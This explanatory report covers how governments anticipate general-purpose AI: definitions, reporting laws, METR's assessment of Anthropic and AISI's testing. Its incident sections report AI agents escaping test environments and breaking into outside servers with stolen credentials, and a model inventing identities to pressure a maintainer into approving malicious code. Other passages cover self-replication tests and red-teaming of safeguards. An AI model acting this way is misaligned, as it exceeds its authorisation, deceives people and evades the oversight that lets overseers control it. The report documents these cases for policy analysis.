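# How governments can anticipate general-purpose AI: public science bodies and policy tools

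## General-purpose AI as a problem for science policy

General-purpose AI systems can do many kinds of task, unlike systems built for a single use, such as chess engines. For example, a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, can draft a contract, find a bug in a program and explain a blood test, though nobody designed it specifically for any of these tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all intellectual tasks, though official definitions differ.

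This generality makes the technology hard to govern. A regulator examining a new drug knows which disease it is meant to treat, but the developer of a general-purpose model learns much of what it can do only after training, and users keep finding abilities and faults after release. Ministries therefore have to decide how to fund, test and restrain the technology before they fully know what it can do. Much of that work belongs to science policy, the part of government that pays for research, takes advice from researchers and prepares for what they may produce.

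As of December 2026, general-purpose AI is already very capable. Two years earlier, most people knew AI as a tool for looking things up and making pictures. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, now solve complex, multi-step problems on their own at an expert's level, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). They write code for their developers' own systems. The tasks they can finish keep getting longer, a trend forecasters track with a measure called the time horizon. Some models have also carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorised. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits of frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful because their behaviour becomes harder to explain.

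### What the official terms cover

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the "general-purpose AI model". A model qualifies if it shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of downstream product. The definition applies however the developer puts the model on the market, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It does not use human performance as a benchmark. A fairly weak model can qualify, and its developer must then give the authorities documentation. A compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the amount of arithmetic used in training, helps identify the models whose developers have heavier duties.

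The British government preferred the term "frontier AI" when it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It meant highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The threshold moves as models improve, so a frontier model of 2023 is well behind the frontier in 2026. A moving threshold suited the government because it wanted an agenda for a summit and a remit for a testing body, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), rather than a basis for drafting duties for companies.

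American defence legislation has referred to AGI by name. Senator Mike Rounds's bill, the US Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), covers AI systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" and distinguishes them from narrow systems built for specific jobs. The word "potential" means that a system could qualify before it had matched human performance on any task, and Rounds did not specify which tasks count or who would measure performance. This vagueness matters little, because the bill placed no duty on developers. It would have had a Pentagon committee study the path to AGI, adversaries' progress towards it and its military uses. Congress later created such a body, the AI Futures Steering Committee.

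The EU definition is based on how widely useful a model can be, the British term on how the model compares with other models, and the Senate bill's definition on how it compares with people. A small chatbot model from 2024 is a general-purpose AI model under the EU definition but is not frontier AI under the British one, and few people in Washington would consider it AGI.

### Executive Order 14434

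The US executive branch has since adopted a term that makes no such distinction. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy papers. The order's stated reason, as printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, is that frontier systems do much more than imitate or automate pieces of human intelligence. A week earlier Trump had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Hindustan Times also described the change as an attempt to shift negative views of AI, and cited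 a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% wanted stricter guardrails.

The new name, "Super Intelligence", has the same legal meaning as the old one. The order uses the existing statutory definition, which a legal analysis on Mondaq restates as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. Under this definition, the new name covers even an email spam filter.

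*'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) pointed out that the term Trump picked already had a technical meaning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and company leaders still mean something like that when they warn about it. An American official who wants to write a memo about AI that surpasses people, rather than AI in general, can no longer rely on the usual word for it.

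The order has little immediate effect on companies. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains that it changes no statute, puts no obligation on private parties and carries no penalty. Its one consequential clause gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, 60 days to send Trump draft legislation with a federal definition of Super Intelligence. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, Kratsios had to assess whether the new definition should modify or replace the statutory definition of AI, list the other statutes that would need amending, and recommend any further presidential action.

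*Trump Says SEC Will Make 'Super Intelligence' Mandatory in Place of 'AI'* (Faisal, 2026) puts Kratsios's deadline for delivering a definition at 28 November 2026. No definition had become public by early December, but Kratsios may still have delivered one on time, because the order does not specify whether anyone outside the White House gets to see it. Either way, only Congress can change the statute, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

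A new definition would matter more than the new name. Federal contract clauses, grant programmes and reporting duties depend on the current wording, as the Mondaq analysis observes, so a broader or narrower definition could change what they cover. Trump has focused on the name, announcing in late November that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, would soon make it mandatory. The SEC gave no details, and a binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

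### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

Governments are in a bind that the British technology-policy scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a technology is easiest to steer early, when little money or habit depends on it, but that nobody then knows enough about its harms to justify steering it. By the time the harms are plain, firms and users have adapted to the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He noted that a British royal commission on the motor car in the early twentieth century thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

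People quote the Collingridge dilemma more often than Collingridge's answer to it. He wanted decision-makers to assume that they would be wrong, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. That meant preferring choices that are easy to reverse, actively looking for signs of error, and keeping alternatives available. On this view, a public body that tests AI models is useful mainly if somebody can still act on a bad result.

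AI fits the dilemma imperfectly. A company that runs a model on its own computers can alter or withdraw it quickly, which makes late control much easier than it was with roads. But if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and no one can recall them. The early and late stages also overlap. Officials are already dealing with cyberattacks while they guess at what the next model may be able to do.

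The pacing problem is a related but simpler concern that law changes more slowly than technology. The legal scholar Gary Marchant and two co-editors used the phrase in the subtitle of a 2011 book on emerging technologies. Collingridge worried about ignorance, but the pacing problem would remain even if legislators knew everything, because drafting, negotiating and phasing in a law takes years.

The EU's AI Act illustrates both the pacing problem and Collingridge's argument. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators added a chapter on them. The Act passed in 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the draft. Speed alone would not have helped, because a law passed within months of the 2021 draft would have left out the models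 that now cause widespread concern. A government that considers only the pacing problem will want to legislate faster, but it may then lock in rules written before the technology is well understood, as Collingridge's argument implies.

### The OECD's five elements

Attempts to get around this are usually called anticipatory governance, which means preparing institutions and policies for several possible futures of a technology before its effects are clear. The best-known official version is the five-element Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies, published in 2024 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies that sets policy standards. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) explains what each element means for AI.

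Guiding values come first, so that governments and developers agree on what to protect before they debate how to protect it. For AI, the OECD points to its own AI Principles, which it adopted in 2019 and updated in May 2024. They consist of five values, such as transparency and respect for human rights, and five recommendations to governments. Strategic intelligence is the organised collection of evidence about where a technology is going. It includes real-time monitoring, such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, technology assessment (organised public study of what a technology may do to society), and strategic foresight, in which experts think through several possible futures.

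Stakeholder engagement ranges from informing people, through public consultation, to developing policy jointly with them. Timing matters more than format, and *How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies*, a short OECD account of the framework, recommends involving people while they can still influence what happens next. Agile regulation means rules that officials can adjust as they learn. Its tools include technical standards, codes of business conduct and regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings where firms get temporary legal room to try something new while the regulator watches. The fifth element is international co-operation, on the reasoning that AI developers and users work across borders and incompatible national rules would undercut one another.

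The framework is a sensible checklist that covers most of what governments do about advanced AI, but there is little evidence that it works. Perset and colleagues mostly map the OECD's existing projects onto the five headings, and they acknowledge that many government efforts are still at an early stage. The framework also offers little guidance on whether to act when monitoring turns up a worrying but ambiguous sign. The Incidents Monitor relies on news reports, so it can pick up harms that reach the press but not a test result that a company keeps private.

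US opposition to global control of AI is a more immediate difficulty for international co-operation. On 23 September 2026, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt at "a globalist scheme of control" for the technology, MeriTalk reported. He supported international dialogue, provided it does not lead to global governance.

### Who does the research

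Ten years ago a science ministry could reasonably have seen AGI research as scattered work by universities and companies. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, made the first systematic survey in 2017 and found 45 active projects in 30 countries. Many were in universities. The largest included the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a brain-simulation programme funded by the EU. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 projects in 37 countries.

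Those surveys are now out of date, and even at the time their counts of projects could mislead, because a two-person laboratory and DeepMind each counted as one. The counts also could not show how much the cost of computing would come to matter. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 attributed nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry, up from 60% the year before. Trump needed only six companies when he sought safety promises from frontier developers in September 2026. According to Arnold & Porter, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with him. China's leading models also come from companies.

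A science ministry's usual tools are poorly suited to general-purpose AI. The ministry can choose which proposals to fund, attach conditions to the money and build shared laboratories. These all influence researchers who need public funds, but a company that pays for its own chips and staff can ignore a change in grant priorities. The company also holds the best evidence about its own models. The ministry can still fund research that companies neglect and train people to understand the technology, but the government needs a frontier developer's consent, a contract or a law to change what that developer does.

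### Washington in 2016 and in 2026

The US government used to hold that general AI was not an urgent policy concern. In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council, which co-ordinates federal science policy, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Its Committee on Technology agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about it "should have little impact on current policy".

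The committee's second argument was stronger than its forecast. It held that near-term policy should be almost the same whether or not the long-term fears were justified, which meant dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible and funding research on later ones. If the committee was right, a wrong guess about dates does little damage, but it was right only to the extent that current and future problems call for the same preparations. Hiring people who can test a dangerous model, or agreeing who takes charge in an emergency, takes years, and the ordinary AI problems of 2016 gave no one a reason to start. The committee also saw the need for warning, and recommended that industry keep the government informed about progress, including milestones that might soon be reached.

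A science committee had set the subject of powerful AI aside in 2016, but by 2026 the White House no longer described it as distant. Executive Order 14434 declares a new era. An earlier order, 14409 of June 2026, made it US policy to promote "AI innovation and security" by working with the private sector (Federal Register, 2026). It also called for a voluntary framework, due by 1 August, under which companies would disclose their models to the government (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

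The United States government still preferred few binding rules in 2026, but its main reason had changed from the belief that general AI was far off, which it held in 2016, to the need to beat China. Trump told the General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth", and mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all". He also said that the government would monitor the technology and could use existing law-enforcement powers when necessary. Congress may go further. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write AI bills and to investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

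## How governments get information from AI developers

A government that does no frontier research has to get most of its facts about frontier models from the companies that build them. Anyone can test a released model, but only the developer knows how it trained the model, what went wrong in testing and how capable the next one already is. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that policymakers find it hard to tell how fast AI is progressing because most research happens inside the leading companies.

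Governments have tried to get information from AI developers by requiring them to give notice of large training runs, publish safety plans and report accidents. They also protect employees who speak out, and they use the work of outside assessors to whom companies give access.

### Notice of large training runs

President Joe Biden created the first American reporting duty for frontier developers with Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies training or planning to train a model above a set size had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, their protections against theft and sabotage, who held the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing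 power.

Commerce began with a survey of companies in early 2024. That September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. Companies would report every quarter on work under way or planned for the next six months, and would have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. Anyone who wilfully fails to comply with a demand under the Defense Production Act can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. The bureau never finalized the rule. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Congress has not replaced it.

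The reporting duty applied from the start of training, so officials could have heard about a model months before customers did. But its legal basis was weak. Critics objected that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure military supplies, a purpose that has little to do with supervising software companies. Because the duty also rested on an executive order, the next president could end it without Congress.

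The EU put a similar duty into its AI Act. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also keep technical documentation that the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, can demand to see. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission still relies on developers to calculate how much compute their models use, although it can designate a model itself if it learns of one another way.

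### Published safety frameworks

California and New York also seek information on how developers plan to address a model's dangers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year. According to Brookings, the framework must cover the standards the company follows, independent assessment, internal governance, protection for the weights of unreleased models, and incident response. Before releasing a new frontier model or modifying an old one, the developer must also publish a report on the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, along with the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments.

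Under California's SB 53, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a single fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% in the EU.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, brought the act closer to California's law but also gave a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that lawmakers had originally wanted fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million after the technology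 industry lobbied against the bill.

In both states the company writes its own framework, so a cautious company can end up with stricter obligations than a careless one. The benefit is that the state can hold the company to that framework. Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it ignores its own published framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

The EU's reporting system is less public. Companies that signed its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each of their riskiest models. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act's underlying duties still apply to it, and it must show in some other way that it meets them.

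### Incident reports

All three laws require developers to report serious incidents, on quite different timetables.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
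| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's deadline was one of the most contentious points in the negotiations, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. A company may need more than three days to understand what happened, but an official who hears about a dangerous model two weeks late may be unable to respond in time. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that the new office can accept a federal reporting standard in place of New York's, which would spare companies from reporting twice.

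California's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires an incident report to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The state may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the public cannot obtain them through a records request (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

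How a law defines an incident matters more than its reporting deadline. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data (Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose this, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that published transparency proposals in August 2026.

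Most of California's categories of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company that hurts no one can fall outside all of these categories. The EU's code seems to fit such a case better because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the AI Act is aimed at models on the European market and may not cover one still in testing.

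Other companies disclosed similar cases. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta had reported a testing incident of its own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic also said that, during a test conducted by Britain's AISI, one of its models had invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code.

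The companies disclosed more than the law required, but their record is hard to interpret because nobody outside them knows how many incidents they did not disclose. An intrusion with an outside victim is likely to become public eventually, but if a model misbehaves entirely within its developer's own systems, the developer may be the only one who ever knows.

### Employees who speak out

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to public safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. An employee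 who suffers retaliation can sue, and a court can make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office accepts anonymous reports. In the US, an AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been pending in Congress since May 2025.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how much these laws leave open. In early October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records on the Hugging Face break-in (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

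Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He replied that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property. In a joint letter, the three researchers said they had followed the working norms of the time and co-ordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They worried that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

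OpenAI said an internal investigation found that the researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that it also uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It did not describe the breach, saying that employment matters are private.

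Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. If Korbak is right about the motive, SB 53 might cover his internal warnings, provided he had reason to see the kind of danger the law specifies. His conversations with METR are less likely to qualify because the statute's list of recipients does not include nonprofits. This gap is a problem because outside assessors do so much of the checking and depend on employees who feel free to answer their questions.

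### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of a frontier developer so far. It examines how much Anthropic was speeding up its progress by using AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems (automated AI R&D). If the effect were large enough, dangerous capabilities could appear with little warning.

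The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on computing, headcount, AI use and test results, including results for unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

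METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main evidence was an Anthropic index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers.

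The headline estimate is uncertain. Reasonable changes to the method gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's models were also close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to measure. Even so, METR had access to information that outsiders did not. In August, the Institute for Progress had noted that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up.

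Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and say where redactions mattered, but it acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

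A second review, published the same day, shows what readers can miss without inside access. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

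All this access depended on Anthropic's consent. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through, the company dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. These problems are familiar in auditing, and METR deserves credit for publishing them, but a government would be unwise to rely solely on access that a company can withdraw for its understanding of AI progress.

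Companies have since promised more access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which will publish its findings. OpenAI has said it will also bring in assessors. The September White House accord commits its six signatories to using an external auditor or evaluator, but Trump called it only morally binding. None of these arrangements entitles a government to see the unredacted evidence.

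The EU has stronger formal powers than the United States to get information from AI developers. The European Commission can demand information from a developer, evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and require access to the model, including its source code. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), works through agreements with the companies.

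### Trade secrets

Companies object to disclosure mainly because it would help their rivals. The concern is legitimate, since a competitor might need only a few weeks to copy a training method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. McCandlish argues that publication would speed up the whole industry, an objection that a government concerned about safety would find harder to dismiss.

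A company that has reason not to publish its evidence could still show it to officials in confidence. SB 53 already works this way for incident reports and for summaries of the risks from internal models. But an agency holding the methods of every frontier developer would be an attractive target for foreign spies. It could limit the damage from a breach by sending staff to read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, much as METR did.

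The Institute for Progress wants more information made public. It argues that most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the industry's general technical trends, so publishing them would reveal little. It also notes that the companies used to be more open, citing OpenAI's detailed description of GPT-3's design and training in 2020. It thinks the public interest in figures about an individual company's use of AI in research outweighs their commercial sensitivity, but it would keep some cutting-edge breakthroughs private.

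A few months later, Anthropic redacted some of the same kinds of information, so at least one leading developer disagrees about how much rivals already know. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement, which is a good reason to start with confidential reports to government.

### Reports that nobody reads

Agencies may also collect documents they lack the staff to understand. Anthropic's August risk report was 186 pages long. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praised the company for voluntarily disclosing alarming facts, but also noted the burden of reading such a document every so often. California's reports go to an agency better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, and New York's will go to a regulator of banks and insurers.

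METR's work took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. At that rate, putting the same question to six companies once a year would take roughly three or four full-time experts, which most governments could afford. Finding the right people is harder, because they must be able to spot a weak argument and AI companies pay very well. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample and its questions were too coarse. An official without research experience might well have accepted the survey.

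METR's view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as it received more detailed information, so even experts could have reached a different conclusion in a two-week inspection.

The Institute for Progress has proposed a staff of 184 for CAISI and, more recently, a budget of at least $84 million a year. It would also let CAISI post staff inside frontier companies and report directly to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet. Officials on site could ask follow-up questions, which a written report does not allow. But they might grow too close to the companies, particularly if they hope to work there later.

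### Models that stay inside the company

A law that starts to apply to a model only when it goes on sale can miss the period when the law is most needed. Developers use new models internally before release, often to build the next ones, and OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Under SB 53, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The Institute for Progress points out that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires any disclosure specifically about automated AI R&D.

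Two federal bills would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to publicly explain how they decide to use a model internally, send the Commerce Department confidential risk summaries, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report when an internal model, unprompted, shows that it can materially speed up or automate AI research.

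The Institute for Progress supports requiring companies to disclose their risk management, incidents and the documents that set out how a model should behave, and protecting whistleblowers. It would let companies decide whether to publish their measurements of AI progress and automated research. This keeps the legal burden small, but it lets companies withhold the figures governments most need to anticipate the next model. These include the gap in capability between a company's internal and public models, the share of computing that goes to experiments designed by AI, and how often a person reviews the work. A company with alarming figures would have the strongest reason to withhold them. Congress could require these figures in the confidential reports that the FRONTIER Act already proposes, where the objection that disclosure would help rivals is weakest.

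## Public laboratories that test AI models

Governments can check some of what developers tell them by testing the models themselves. The best-known public bodies doing this are Britain's AISI and the US government's CAISI. Both run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and often receive models before the public does. Neither can compel a company to hand over a model, so they rely on companies' co-operation.

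### One evaluation from start to finish

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes most stages of its biology testing. AISI first gets access to a model through voluntary agreements with the major developers (Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*). Its staff normally use the model remotely through the developer's programming interface, without holding a copy of the weights.

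Testers receive a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at a particular point in its development. It may predate the public release or have different safeguards. If a model refuses every question about dangerous biology, testers learn little about its capabilities in that area, so they want a version with reduced safeguards for capability tests. To test how well the safeguards work, they need the version that customers will use.

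AISI then chooses which ability to measure. In biology, it is concerned that a model might replace some of the specialist training that risky work has so far required. It therefore tests models' scientific knowledge and their ability to write laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for experiments) and work out why an experiment has failed. It also checks some models against the risk thresholds their developers have set.

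For the knowledge test, AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. It keeps the questions private and withholds details of its riskiest tasks to prevent misuse. People with biology PhDs or equivalent professional experience answered the same questions and scored 38% on average. AISI reports that the best models beat these experts by up to 60%, meaning 60% more than 38%, or about 61% of the available marks.

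Other language models do much of the marking, because people could not read so many long answers quickly. AISI is still working on how to check these automatic markers. Each model normally attempts each task ten times, which gives a success rate for that task, and the overall score is the average of those rates. AISI calculates the uncertainty with the standard formula

standard error = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the success rates across tasks and n is the number of tasks. With 280 questions and a standard deviation of 0.4, for example, the standard error would be about 2.4 percentage points. A one-point difference between two models would then mean very little. The formula also says nothing about whether the questions were the right ones to ask.

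Protocols are harder to mark. AISI grades them from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. It then had some of the protocols carried out in a real laboratory to check that the grades reflected what would work. In a separate study, it compared two similar groups of people without a scientific background, one using frontier models and the other using only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher in the group using models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have.

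Public laboratories send their test results to officials and to the model's developer. For its first two years, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shared results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the findings will inform policy decisions and guide work with developers, but outsiders can rarely tell which decisions a test has changed.

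AISI's feedback to developers is easier to see in its tests of safeguards, in which staff pose as attackers and help companies fix the weaknesses they find. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get the first to answer forbidden biology questions reliably, and more than seven hours with the second. AISI attributes such progress to extra layers of protection that several companies have added. Nobody has shown how much of this progress came from AISI's advice, and companies still decide whether to release their models.

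### What AISI has found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit that November, and gave it its current name in February 2025 to emphasise crime and national security.

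AISI had more than 30 researchers on its technical team by May 2024, according to its *Blog*, and has since grown to more than 100 technical staff. Its annual budget is roughly $80 million, according to a comparison in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. AISI tests models, funds outside research, and publishes Inspect, a free software toolkit that anyone can use to build and run evaluations.

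By late 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the best result achieved by any model at each date:

| Ability | Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Cyber | Tasks suited to someone early in a security career | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (late 2025) |
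| Biology | Private open-ended questions | 40% below the expert score (2022) | 60% above it (2025) |
| Self-replication | 11 simplified tasks that a model would need to master to copy itself | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |

The self-replication figure sounds the most alarming, but it also needs the most careful interpretation, because the tasks are simplified and the models did worst at the later steps. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

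AI models' cyber ability has improved especially fast. AISI builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges, in which a model must complete a long attack without help. In late 2025, models could increasingly complete the easiest of the first three stages of one nine-stage range, but rarely the other two. By the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete an entire simulated attack in one of AISI's ranges. A minister still relying on the December report six months later would have had a badly outdated view of what models could do.

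AISI has also measured how quickly dangerous abilities spread to open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July 2026 it found that the leading open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government that learns of a dangerous ability in a closed model may therefore have about half a year before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

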